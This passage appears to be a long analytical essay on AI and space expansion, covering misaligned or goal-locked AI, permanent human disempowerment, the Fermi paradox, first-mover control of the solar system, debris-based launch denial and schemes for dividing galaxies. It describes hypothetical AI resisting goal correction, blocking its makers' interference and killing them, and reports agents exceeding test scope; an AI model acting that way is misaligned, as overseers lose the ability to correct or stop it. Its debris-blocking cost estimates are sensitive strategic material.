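A fixed rule is more likely to cause permanent delay. If the AI may launch only once it can prove that nothing will go wrong, and some dangers can be discovered only by launching, it will never be allowed to launch. Requiring everyone's consent would have the same effect, because some people think other worlds should stay as they are, and more study is unlikely to persuade all of them. Designers who fear a reckless AI have good reasons to give it such rules, but they would need to add a way to relax them, which a reckless person could misuse.

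If a misaligned AI's goal has no upper limit and no deadline, the whole argument from usefulness applies to it, and it has no reason to hesitate over what people would think of the result. It might settle space more successfully than any other settler. It would also have a reason to keep its makers from interfering while they could still stop it, and after the first probes left, nobody at home could call them back. Humanity might get nothing, or whatever the AI had some reason to spare.

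Lastly, a well-meaning AI might lock in a mistaken ideal. Omohundro expects AI systems to protect their goals from modification. If an AI were told to fill space with flourishing lives by makers who had a slightly wrong idea of flourishing, it would see any later correction as a loss, because the corrected probes would create less of what it now values. It would therefore have a reason to take the same precautions that would keep a good plan from drifting, such as copying its goals with great care and rejecting messages from home that ask it to change them.

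Designers could try to avoid this by directing the AI towards whatever people would want after further thought. The AI would then accept corrections that came from that process. But somebody would still have to decide whose views count, how long people have to deliberate and when the decision is final, and a mistake in those choices could become as permanent as a mistake about flourishing.

### If people survive and machines take the rest

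In a middle case between extinction and success, a superintelligence keeps nearly all of the reachable universe for its own purposes and lets humanity live on with a small part. Some writers on AI call this permanent disempowerment. People might be safe, healthy and free to run their own affairs, but they could never get more resources than the AI allowed or overrule it on anything it cared about.

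One reason to expect this outcome is that keeping people alive would take few resources, since Earth needs only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An AI trained on human writing might pick up at least a slight concern for human welfare, much as most people would rather save an intelligent species from extinction if they could do so without giving anything up. It might also spare humanity for strategic reasons, for example to show other powerful agents it met that it could be trusted. And because a mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour, it might treat people better than people treat farm animals, which suffer because people want something from them.

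Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of efforts to build superintelligence, replies that Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to about $77 out of a $170 billion fortune, yet strangers who ask a billionaire for $77 seldom get it. An agent may refuse to give something up even when it would lose very little. The agent in the meadow example valued the meadow, but not enough to leave it intact.

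Humanity would have one advantage over people who ask billionaires for money, because billionaires receive countless requests and humanity would be a single, very noticeable cause. People spend money to protect endangered species and historic buildings, and a similar proportion of a superintelligence's resources would be ample for humanity. But people also let many species die out, mostly by taking their habitat for other uses.

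Sparing Earth might also require the AI to give up more than the planet's share of sunlight suggests. Industry would begin here, so leaving the planet intact could slow the first stage of expansion. Each year's delay would lose only three or so galaxies, a tiny proportion of the whole, but an AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible would consider that a far greater loss than a little sunlight. The most dangerous period would therefore be the beginning, when Earth's material was most useful and the AI was not yet secure against people. The AI might also satisfy a weak concern for humanity without sparing the planet, by scanning everyone's brain before using Earth and then running or rebuilding the people later, or just keeping the records.

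Even if the AI spares humanity, people disagree about how bad the outcome would be, mostly because their values differ. The sunlight reaching Earth provides more than 20 megawatts for each of eight billion people, thousands of times what civilisation now uses per person. If the AI let humanity have the whole Sun, each person would have about a quarter of the solar power that now reaches the entire Earth. With that and the medicine a superintelligence could provide, people might live much longer and better than anyone does today. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now, or who thinks a happy and peaceful solar system is nearly as good as a future can be, could reasonably call this a triumph.

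But the Sun's output is only about one part in 10²⁰ of the total output of the galaxies within reach. Keeping only the Sun would be almost as great a loss as extinction if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well and the AI's use of everything else is worthless. People who would welcome AI successors to humanity do not assume the second condition.

Another objection applies regardless of the number of galaxies. People would live under a power they could not remove, and they would be safe only as long as it remained benevolent. If its goals or those of its successors changed after a million years, humanity would be unable to defend itself. A limited supply of energy would also limit how long people could survive after the stars burned out and how far they could develop their minds. Many people would consider this a serious loss even if they were comfortable, as a well-treated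 prisoner might.

The middle case also gives people who care about the far future a reason not to rush. Delaying superintelligence by a thousand years would lose about one part in five million of the reachable universe. If the delay raised humanity's eventual share from one star to even 1 per cent of what was left, the gain would far exceed that loss. But the delay would harm those who would die in the meantime, and on Bostrom's later figures they might have good reason to reject it.

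*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rejects the common view that alignment either fails and leaves humanity permanently disempowered, or succeeds and takes care of everything else. The middle case supports this rejection, because permanently disempowered people could live comfortably around the Sun or survive as a stored file. Which outcome they got might depend on agreements or safeguards made while they still had bargaining power.

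### How little present systems show

Current AI systems mostly work on tasks that people give them, which last hours or days, and none has had the chance to choose whether to settle space. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Agents do sometimes exceed their permitted scope, then, but doing so on an assigned task is not evidence of a lasting aim to gather resources.

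Asking AI models about settling the galaxy would not help much, because their answers depend on how the user words the question, on the science fiction and forum posts in their training data, and on what their developers rewarded. The models have also never had to give anything up for their answers. Ivliev used ChatGPT and Claude to help draft his case for probes, and either could presumably have helped Popov draft his case against probes.

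An experiment on behaviour would be more informative. Researchers could give an agent enough computing power to finish a task, make more available, and record how often the agent takes the extra when doing so wouldn't improve the result. They could then gradually increase the benefit of taking it, tell the agent that the extra belongs to somebody else, and see at what point the agent stops taking it. This would test the table's second and third rows on a real system. It would not show how a far more capable successor, trained differently and whose makers had much less power over it, would treat a planet it had no use for.

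## What the empty sky says about machine expansion

The history of the galaxy might show whether highly capable AI would spread through space, which today's far less capable systems can't show. If intelligent life arose elsewhere billions of years ago and built advanced AI, its machines have had ample time to reach the Solar System. Nobody has found a trace of them, here or anywhere else. The conflict between this absence and arguments that alien civilisations should be common is called the Fermi paradox. One possible explanation is that advanced machines stay at home, in which case the absence would be evidence about how the AI that people are trying to build would behave.

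### From settlers to self-copying probes

According to Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II*, the physicist Enrico Fermi only asked where everybody was. The argument that nobody is there comes from Hart's *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). Hart starts from what he calls "Fact A", that no beings from space live on Earth now. He imagines travellers who settle the 100 nearest stars and whose colonies then send out expeditions. They would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years at a tenth of light speed, or in about twice that time if they paused between trips.

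The galaxy is about 10 billion years old. If aliens exist but haven't had time to reach us, the first starfaring species took some 5,000 periods of two million years to appear, and we followed within a single period. Hart thinks this is too great a coincidence. He also rejects explanations based on motives. A civilisation might prefer contemplation to travel, or destroy itself, but the same would have to be true of every civilisation in the galaxy at every stage of its history. An explanation that holds 90 per cent of the time fails, because one exception is enough to settle the galaxy.

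Hart wrote mainly about living settlers. In 1980 Frank Tipler put self-replicating probes in their place, which gives the argument its machine form:

1. If technological civilisations had been common, at least one would have launched such probes.
2. The probes would have filled the galaxy in a small fraction of its age.
3. They would have reached the Solar System and changed it too much for us to miss, or to exist.
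4. We exist and see no such change, so nobody in the galaxy ever launched them.

Tipler concluded that there are no other civilisations because none of their machines are in our solar system. But we would also find no machines here if the galaxy were full of civilisations whose machines never left their home systems.

Replacing settlers with machines also weakens some objections. In models of settlement, large regions can stay empty because some planets suit settlers better than others, but those differences should matter less to a machine. Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested that civilisations might build hunters to destroy self-copying probes, but a 2019 study by Duncan Forgan found that hunters would generally not reduce the number of probes much.

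### Millions of galaxies instead of one

Armstrong and Sandberg used their calculations for intergalactic probes to count the galaxies from which probes could already have reached us. Probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have come from 2.57 million galaxies. For probes launched five billion years ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light, the number is 388 million.

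This makes any explanation based on behaviour much harder to defend. Suppose that each of the 2.57 million galaxies had produced just one civilisation in time, and that each civilisation had a 99.9999 per cent chance of dying out or staying at home. On average, two or three would still have launched, and there would be only about an 8 per cent chance that none did.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, asks how many launches it would take to fill the whole universe. His model has only three adjustable quantities: the rate λ at which each galaxy produces a wave of probes, the speed u of the wave, and the earliest time t_s at which waves can begin. With n galaxies per unit of volume, the fraction of galaxies filled by the present time t₀ is

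$$f = 1 - \exp\left[-\lambda(t_0 - t_s) - \frac{4\pi n\lambda u^3}{3}\int_{t_s}^{t_0}\left(\int_{t'}^{t_0}\frac{dt''}{a(t'')}\right)^{3}dt'\right]$$

The first term in the exponent covers a galaxy that launches its own wave, and the second covers waves that arrive from elsewhere. Dividing by a(t), the relative size of space, accounts for the expansion of space. Tipler had suggested that probes should have filled most of the universe by now, but he never published a calculation that included cosmic expansion.

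If waves of probes could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and travel at a tenth of light speed, half the universe would be full today even if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched one. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough. A more cautious estimate starts the waves at 7.3 billion years, to allow for the age of the oldest known rocky planets. At a tenth of light speed, one galaxy in 240,000 would then have to launch a wave. A half-full universe would leave plenty of room for us, but by the same formula, ten times as many launches would fill 99.9 per cent of it.

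These limits apply only to probes that leave a region without observers like us. Kipping bases them on the fact that we exist rather than on how dark the sky looks, and he admits that this creates a difficulty. If nobody can arise where the probes have been, all observers will find themselves in regions the probes haven't reached, however few of those remain. Our existence is therefore almost no evidence about how full the universe is, under the self-sampling assumption that we should reason as if we were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist.

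The self-indication assumption favours hypotheses with more observers. If observers and launches become more common together, it makes our existence evidence for machines that expand, because the number of observers is proportional to λe^(−kλ), where k is a constant, and is highest when the universe is about 63 per cent full. If civilisations could be numerous while launches stayed rare, the same assumption would instead favour a crowded universe whose machines rarely expand. Kipping objects that a crowded universe seems to conflict with our failure to detect other civilisations, although he acknowledges that searches have covered little of the sky.

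### If almost nobody is there

The simplest explanation for the empty sky is that civilisations are extremely rare. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that this is unsurprising, and that the paradox comes from treating guesses as known values.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which nine factors are multiplied together to get the chance that a star produces a civilisation. If each factor is exactly 0.1, that chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars would contain about 100 civilisations on average, and the probability of an empty galaxy would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor is instead equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2, the average number of civilisations is still 100, but the probability of an empty galaxy rises to 21 per cent, because a few very low factors are enough to make civilisations extremely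 rare.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses realistic ranges, especially for the origin of life, and estimates a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. These estimates don't yet consider that we have seen no sign of other civilisations. Including that evidence raises them to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe. The low figures come from failed searches for radio signals. The high ones come from the absence of settlement, in a model that assumes civilisations do settle the galaxy, so they can't help decide whether machines would expand into space.

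If we see no sign of other civilisations because they are rare, the silence is no reason to think that AI would not expand into space. Sandberg and colleagues also conclude that the silence is little evidence about humanity's chances of survival, since the improbable step probably lies in the past. They note that this conclusion could change if the share of civilisations that become detectable were radically uncertain. Someone who has no idea what advanced machines do might well think it is.

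### If the expanders are still on their way

Hanson, Martin and colleagues reach nearly the opposite view of machines in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They estimate that fast-expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one 200 million to two billion years from now.

We don't see them because a fast wave arrives soon after its own light. Ignoring the expansion of space, a wave that starts a billion light years away and moves at half light speed arrives a billion years after the first light from it. At 99 per cent of light speed, the gap is only about 10 million years. Few observers live during so short a gap, and nobody like us evolves where the wave has passed, so most observers see nothing. Under the model, our empty sky is therefore strong evidence against expansion slower than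 about a third of light speed.

The case for such civilisations rests on the claim that humanity appeared surprisingly early. If evolution has to pass several very unlikely steps, the chance of passing them all grows as a power of the time available, and most advanced life should arise much later than now, around stars that outlast the Sun. Expanding civilisations would explain why we are early, because they would fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. Kipping notes that other scientists have forcefully challenged the premise about unlikely steps. If that premise is wrong, Hanson and colleagues have still shown that an empty sky is compatible with machines that expand very fast, but they have much less reason to think such machines exist.

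### An AI that outlives its makers

Another possibility is that AI destroys civilisations before they spread. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that AI improves much faster than spaceflight, so civilisations are likely to build superintelligence while they still live on one planet. He suggests that they typically last 100 to 200 years after they begin to use radio. With optimistic assumptions about life, the number of civilisations transmitting in the galaxy at any time is about 0.01 times their lifetime in years. That gives one or two civilisations, few enough for searches to have missed.

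This explains why nobody hears the makers, but not why nobody sees the AI. In one of Garrett's examples, a superintelligence that no longer needs its makers kills them with an engineered virus. That superintelligence would survive, and Garrett says that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. He takes their absence as further evidence that something stops civilisations early, but the makers' deaths would not stop the machines.

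Garrett partly answers this in an article for The Conversation, where he says that a nuclear war started by AI-controlled weapons could destroy the AI systems too. Such a war might happen before any AI could survive without people. This is plausible for some civilisations, but his formula implies that a new one appears in the galaxy every century, or about 50 million in the past five billion years. If even one in 10 million left behind an AI that survived and expanded, there would have been five such AIs, and any one of them could have filled the galaxy. So Garrett must also claim that AI practically always dies with its makers or stays at home after killing them. Either way, the silence is no reason to worry less about AI risk, since an AI with no interest in expanding into space could still be deadly on Earth.

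### Small and quiet machines

Ivliev thinks rational civilisations would send out backup probes. He infers from the silence that old civilisations able to run an automated industry in space probably never arose close enough to reach us, because at least one would have sent something. Any that arose elsewhere would be hard to see because their probes would be mostly dormant. His "quiet expansion filter" is therefore mostly another rarity explanation, which places the obstacle just before self-extending industry in space. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from that point, so on his view the danger is still ahead.

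The two conclusions are in tension, because the quieter the probes are, the less anyone can infer from not having noticed them. Ellery points out that searches have concentrated on other stars and their planets, and that asteroid mining by probes would be hard to distinguish from natural processes. He suggests looking on the Moon for the isotopes that an ancient nuclear reactor would have left.

Astronomers have better evidence about machine expansion on the largest scale. An infrared survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation used more than 85 per cent of the starlight, and only a few in which one might use over half. The survey could have missed a galaxy whose machines used a tenth of its starlight. Armstrong and Sandberg add that machines could occupy a whole galaxy discreetly, using the energy of a single star, with only slightly more effort than occupying it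 openly.

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), by Haqq-Misra and Baum, suggests that exponential growth is not sustainable, so the silence may show only that civilisations don't keep growing that way. The same limit could restrain AI as well as biological settlers. But to explain the silence, it would have to restrain nearly all of them, and even a slow wave of settlement with long pauses would have had time to cross the galaxy.

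### How far silence should move a reader

Suppose that R is someone's starting probability that civilisations are too rare for any to have reached us, and H the probability that advanced machines almost never expand visibly, wherever they arise. Treat the two as independent, and assume that people would have noticed expanding machines if civilisations were common. The silence then rules out only one combination, common civilisations with machines that expand. The new probabilities are

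$$P(\text{rare}) = \frac{R}{1-(1-R)(1-H)}, \qquad P(\text{home}) = \frac{H}{1-(1-R)(1-H)}$$

| Rare, before | Machines stay home, before | Rare, after | Machines stay home, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 99% | 11% |
| 50% | 10% | 91% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 53% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 67% |

(The two can both be true, so they may add up to more than 100 per cent.)

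The silence multiplies the probability that civilisations are rare and the probability that machines stay home by the same amount, so someone who began by thinking rarity five times as likely should still think so afterwards. In the second row, the starting odds are close to those Sandberg and colleagues give for our being alone in the galaxy, and the silence raises the chance that machines stay home only from 10 to 18 per cent. That 18 per cent includes Garrett's case, in which the machines perish with their makers. Only someone who was already nearly sure that civilisations are common should treat the silence as strong evidence about AI.

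The evidence is weaker still if expanders could exist without our noticing them. With a one-in-five chance of missing them, the second row becomes 78 per cent for rarity and 16 per cent for machines that stay home. The chance that civilisations are common and their machines expand falls from 45 to 14 per cent, so it is still a real possibility. Anyone who accepts the self-sampling assumption should change their estimates even less, at least for probes that leave no observers behind.

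We would need evidence about how common civilisations are to tell the two explanations apart. Hanson's 1998 essay *The Great Filter* argues that signs of alien life would be bad news, because the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the bleaker our prospects probably are. The most informative discovery would be a radio signal from a living civilisation in our galaxy. On the 2021 model, if such civilisations last a million years on average, we should expect at least one other to be active in our galaxy now only if fewer than about one in 10 million ever becomes a visible expander.

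## Who would control the first steps in the solar system

If no alien machines have claimed the solar system, its metal and sunlight will go to whoever on Earth first learns to use them on a large scale. That might be a state, a company or an AI. A swarm of solar collectors that captured half the Sun's light would give its owner about a billion times the energy that reaches Earth. The owner might gain this power without fighting anyone, by growing too fast for rivals to catch up.

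Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages. One party might gain control on Earth, through the most powerful AI or through self-copying machines. If nobody does, the competition moves to the solar system, where the prize is a Dyson swarm. If several powers end up sharing the Sun, it moves on to the galaxy. Stone guesses that about 70 per cent of the outcome depends on events on Earth, about 30 per cent on events in the solar system, and almost none on events in the wider galaxy. One reason is that the owner of a swarm could stop others from leaving. A rival using lasers to push a probe towards Alpha Centauri would need a clear path for the beam, which the swarm's owner could block.

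### How a head start turns into control

Suppose two rivals build the same kind of self-copying industry from the same starting size, and each industry doubles in time T. If one rival starts h years before the other, its industry will be

$$2^{h/T}$$

times as large when the other begins, and it will keep that advantage for as long as both grow at the same rate.

| Doubling time | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 2 years | Lead of 5 years |
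|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 64 times | 17 million times | over 10¹⁸ times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 5 years | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |

Binder calculates that an automated economy on Earth would double in size roughly every year. At that rate of growth in space, a first mover with a five-year lead over a rival would hold about 97 per cent of the sunlight by the time the two had used it all. A thousandth of a full swarm of solar collectors would already collect about two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, and would be only ten doublings from completion.

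In one of Stone's examples, somebody spends $500 million on a first set of collectors, which multiply 80-fold in four years. A rival who starts at that point would have to spend $40 billion to catch up, and might not be able to make and launch that much hardware at any price.

The formula assumes that the latecomer copies the leader's design. A rival whose industry doubled every six months instead of every year would erase a five-year lead in five years. Latecomers can often learn from a leader's mistakes, though a leader with good AI would also keep improving its designs. Collectors close to the Sun also shade those farther out, so a latecomer with more heat-resistant collectors could build inside the older swarm and take its light. Stone mentions shading as a reason to doubt that several owners could share the Sun stably, but it also means that the first owner could lose its lead.

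Stone worries that the leader might build a swarm in secret. It could begin as an asteroid-mining business, with thin collectors that are hard to see from Earth, or it could begin on the far side of the Sun. Stone gives secrecy only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and even then not for long. That estimate may be too high. A critic points out that developing the necessary technology would take a research effort larger than Apollo, which nobody could keep secret. Collectors also give off heat whichever way they are turned, which could make them detectable.

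A young industry in space would also be vulnerable because it would depend on supplies from Earth. SpaceX's planned lunar factories, for example, would need chips from Earth, so a government could stop their growth by blocking shipments. The industry would become dangerous later, once it no longer needed anything from Earth.

### Whether Earth would settle it first

The main objection to Stone's account is that anyone able to build a self-copying industry in space could build one on Earth first, where the mines, factories and power lines already are. Every country with the technology would then race to expand its economy at home. One critic of the model argues that none of them would let a rival have even a year's head start, because they would all see how valuable that lead would be.

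Such a race would have plenty of room on Earth, because the sunlight that reaches the planet is roughly 10,000 times the power civilisation now uses, enough for about 13 doublings. Waste heat would make the planet uncomfortably hot well before the last of them. If one bloc's economy doubled every year and another's every 18 months, the faster bloc would be about 20 times as large after 13 years. Growth might also speed up as an economy got bigger, in which case a bloc that began with just over half the world's resources, and didn't trade, would pull steadily ahead of everyone else. Either way, one side could dominate before solar collectors in space mattered much.

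This objection is persuasive if the rivals grow at different speeds. If they stay level, growth on Earth reaches its limit before any of them dominates, and space offers about 31 further doublings to whoever gets there first. A country losing on Earth would also have the strongest reason to gamble on space, although the leader might foresee this and use its power to prevent the launch. Stone's 70 and 30 per cent are guesses, but their order seems right. Events on Earth would largely determine who could compete for space.

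### Closing the door behind oneself

A first mover would be more likely to keep its lead if nobody else could leave Earth. Fin Moorhouse examines one way to prevent others from leaving in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a self-described rough note. The first mover would launch a craft able to build an independent civilisation, then fill low orbits with millimetre-sized grit, so that any later rocket would probably hit some on its way out.

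The expected number of fatal hits per launch is

$$E = n\,\sigma\,v\,T$$

where n is the number of dangerous fragments in each cubic metre, σ the area the rocket presents to them, v their speed relative to it and T the time it spends among them. The chance of getting through is e⁻ᴱ. A rocket crosses the most crowded orbits in about eight minutes, and at present E is around 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one lost rocket in two million. Moorhouse compares this to running across a motorway when a satellite has to drive along it for years.

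Rockets cross these orbits so quickly that accidental debris is unlikely to trap anyone on Earth. In Kessler syndrome, collisions between satellites produce fragments that cause more collisions. Moorhouse thinks this would probably happen within ten years of an industrial explosion if people fail to improve avoidance or clean-up and keep breaking the disposal rules. On his very pessimistic assumptions, E would rise to 0.25, so 78 per cent of rockets would still get through and each successful trip would cost about 28 per cent more. Satellites that stay in those orbits would fare much worse.

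Deliberate debris could do more, because a launch's chance of success falls exponentially as E rises. At E = 10, it would take about 15,000 launches for an even chance of one success. By Forethought's formula, this would need about 58,000 tonnes of grit, or nearly 400 Starship flights. Forethought itself gives 6,000 tons and about 40 flights, but it seems to have lost a factor of ten in converting kilograms to tons. The flights would cost about $58 billion at present prices, or a little over $1 billion if launch costs fall by 98 per cent over 15 years, as Moorhouse projects. He also assumes that every grain is the ideal size and every hit destroys the rocket. In practice, he expects an attacker to need between 10 and 1,000 times as much grit.

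Shielding rockets would make it even harder to block access to space with debris. A thin outer sheet breaks a fast grain into a cloud of smaller particles, which a second wall can absorb. The International Space Station already carries shields of this kind. If a shield stopped 99 per cent of hits, E would fall from 10 to 0.1 and nine rockets in ten would get through. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, a shorter account of the work, calls the extra weight large but manageable.

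An attacker would also need time. Hundreds of launches carrying sand would be hard to explain to other countries, which could bomb the launch pads or launch their own craft before the orbits filled. Launching sand from the Moon would take less than a tenth of the energy per kilogram that launching it from Earth would, but it would take three to six months of repeated passes through the upper atmosphere to settle into low orbits, and most loose sand would never settle there. In a reply under *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* on LessWrong, the author says that deliberate debris had seemed potentially very important for the long-term future but now seems "much less of a big deal".

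Interceptors in orbit may be a better way to block launches. Missiles and space rockets are easiest to hit in their first minutes of flight, when they are slow, hot and bright. The United States plans to put interceptors in orbit as part of Golden Dome, its missile-defence programme. A satellite in low orbit circles Earth in about an hour and a half, so most interceptors are over the wrong place at any given moment. Covering every launch site therefore takes a great many of them, which favours whoever can launch most cheaply.

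The United States would currently control the first steps in the solar system. On Forethought's podcast in November 2026, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the country around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. SpaceX already launches over 80 per cent of all mass, but reaching 99 per cent would require a much bigger lead. If everyone else continued to launch what they do now, SpaceX would have to launch about 99 times as much as all of them combined, or roughly 560 Starship flights a year at 100 tonnes each. Rivals will probably launch more than they do now, which would raise the number of flights needed.

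The value of such a lead depends on what the rockets carry. A constellation of interceptors needs a lot of mass, so 99 per cent of launch capacity would be close to a monopoly. For self-copying factories, a 99-to-1 advantage in starting mass equals fewer than seven doublings, and a rival could make that up with one good small factory that copied itself faster. Parrack and Davidson also list advantages that don't depend on rockets. The first mover could take scarce orbital slots, get more chances to try out designs, and use material found in space, which doesn't have to be launched from Earth. Cheap reusable rockets have opened space to any country, as 80,000 Hours observes, but this access lasts only while the rockets' owner is willing to sell launches.

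Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites, all of which the podcast covers. Strikes on launch sites would probably be the most effective against a country that depends on a few pads, but they would mean bombing a nuclear power. Shooting down its rockets would carry much the same risk. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to lock others out but hold back from using it. That may be right, but China could hardly base its defence on it. Interceptors that can stop a cargo rocket might also stop some of the missiles China would fire in retaliation for a nuclear attack, so China would have a reason to act before the system was complete. Washington could also offer a share in space as part of a wider bargain over AI, which would make launch dominance important even if no race in space ever took place.

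### What the law covers

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars states from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". The New Atlantis traces this approach to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which prevented countries from establishing sovereignty over the continent and made no provision for property rights. The Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them, so Arena Magazine's *An American Moon Economy* exaggerates when it says the drafters never considered that private companies might operate in orbit. But the treaty doesn't settle who owns what a company digs up.

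National laws have filled that gap. In 2015 Congress gave American companies the right to own and sell resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. The usual analogy is fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, reflect the same view of extraction. They also allow for "safety zones" around a site, where others are expected to coordinate with whoever is working there. Cutie, Aravindan and Norlen point out in *One Small Step* (2023) that the Accords do little to resolve conflicts between mining and science, for example over the ice in dark craters near the Moon's poles.

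China and Russia have not signed the Artemis Accords and are planning their own lunar research station. China now calls space a global commons, a term it used to reject. Since both their programme and the US-led Artemis programme are interested in the ice at the Moon's south pole, the first serious dispute may well happen there. Belfer Center's *New Space Race* notes that the main space treaties have barely changed in the meantime, and *Influencing United Nations Space Governance* describes the UN's rules on settlement and the use of resources as vague. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was an earlier attempt at firmer rules. It declared lunar resources the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

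Much depends on the fishing analogy, but it fits self-copying industry poorly. A crew can take fish and leave the sea behind, but a machine that turns a whole asteroid into solar collectors leaves no asteroid for the ban on appropriation to protect. If a mine doubled in size every year, the safety zone around it would have to double too. Nobody owns sunlight, and no rule prevents a company from putting collectors around the Sun or shading someone else's. Stone observes that each step towards a swarm, from mining an asteroid to collecting solar power in space, already has a legal precedent. The treaty does require states to pay due regard to each other's interests, but nobody has yet had to use that duty to restrain anything on this scale.

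The Space Settlement Institute's *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City* goes further in favour of owners. It argues that the treaty leaves open whether land can be private property, and proposes laws under which governments would recognise permanent settlements' claims to the territory around them. Settlers could then sell some of the land to pay for the settlement. It is doubtful that this respects the treaty, because a government that defends a company's title to part of the Moon may in effect be claiming it. The laws would also reward speed, despite existing fears that speed will decide everything.

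### Tickets to the galaxies

The most ambitious proposals for dividing space come from a supplement to *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Its main scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, they also move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. By the end, the two governments have some experience inspecting each other, which makes an agreement about space easier to imagine.

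In the epilogue, people receive claims to space resources and can trade them for assets on Earth. Dividing Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies equally among eight billion people would give each person about two and a half. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a LessWrong post that attacks the scheme, reports several further ideas. People might have to wait before selling their claims. Only a tenth of the resources might be given out at first, with another tenth after a century, another after a millennium, and so on. A tenth might go to people who had behaved altruistically. The supplement also argues that if people expect bargaining power to determine the shares, they will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of reducing its risks.

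The scenario forbids owners from practising slavery or torture. The supplement suggests sending a guardian AI with every interstellar probe to stop settlers from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this idea. Defining torture for unfamiliar kinds of mind is difficult. Replying to a reader of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's authors said that by this point people should mostly hand such questions over to the AIs, but conceded that making AIs good enough at philosophy may be very hard.

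Giving out shares slowly creates a problem that appears only after the first few rounds. If each wait were ten times as long as the one before, the tenth share would come due after ten billion years, when most of the galaxies we can reach now would have moved out of reach. Somebody would have to send probes early to hold those galaxies in trust, and whoever controlled the probes would have a good deal of power over the eventual owners.

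### The objection from inequality

*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* accepts that Plan A would be better than nearly all the futures its author expects, but objects to letting people sell their claims to galaxies. Those who were rich when AI arrived could buy other people's galaxies and keep them forever. The post argues that this would differ from inequality in mansions because energy can extend life, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one.

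This is a weak complaint about poverty, since one galaxy gives off enough power to run about 4 × 10³⁵ human bodies, and its owner would hardly resemble someone who dies for lack of medicine. The post's argument about control is stronger. After the Soviet collapse, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and a few people soon controlled much of the economy. A commenter adds that property gives the rich power, which they can use to change the rules and take still more. The prospect of permanent shares might also make people reckless now, since anyone who expects ownership to be fixed when superintelligence arrives has a reason to grab what they can beforehand and oppose safety measures that would delay their gains.

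How concentrated ownership would become depends on the price at which people sell their claims. A reader of *AI 2040* doubted that there was enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. At $1 million per claim, the $16 trillion that the world's billionaires hold would buy out 16 million people, or 0.2 per cent of humanity. At $10,000, it would buy out a fifth. Many of the world's poorest people would accept $10,000 today, which is why the Russian example is worrying. They would have less need to sell in Plan A, where average real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s. A waiting period would also help them learn what they owned.

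The post suggests making the shares impossible to sell, pledge or lease, as the law already does with many pensions. This would prevent buy-outs, but it would also block the trades that Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* presents as promising, such as giving up distant galaxies in exchange for the Milky Way. Allowing swaps of one region for another while banning sales for money might save some of these trades, but lawyers or AIs would soon find a way to turn swaps into sales.

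The other suggestion is to allocate only the first 1,000 light years now and leave each later shell to some future contest or civic process. Nearly all of space would then remain unallocated, and people could correct a bad rule before the next round. A commenter objected that if a round were decided by headcount, anyone could win it by copying themselves. The author would count all copies of a person as one, but people could still increase their numbers by having children or by making digital minds that are similar to them without being copies. Later rounds would also need an institution that survives at least a thousand years and can take unallocated space away from whoever has reached it. That would be hard for any government, though not as hard as it would be for one generation to get the whole division right.

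### Whether anyone would honour the claims

All this assumes that property rights survive. *On Owning Galaxies* ridicules the belief that shares in an AI company will one day buy moons and galaxies. It attributes this belief to Dwarkesh Patel and Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others, and blames it on a failure of imagination. People respect property on Earth because courts and police enforce it and because owners are useful to one another, but a misaligned superintelligence would not need the courts or the owners.

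An obedient AI might be no better than a disobedient one. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* imagines the head of an AI company who could settle for being a trillionaire or could rule everything within reach, and asks why he would choose the money. To rule, he would need the AI to cooperate and would have to buy off a few people, far fewer than all the world's owners.

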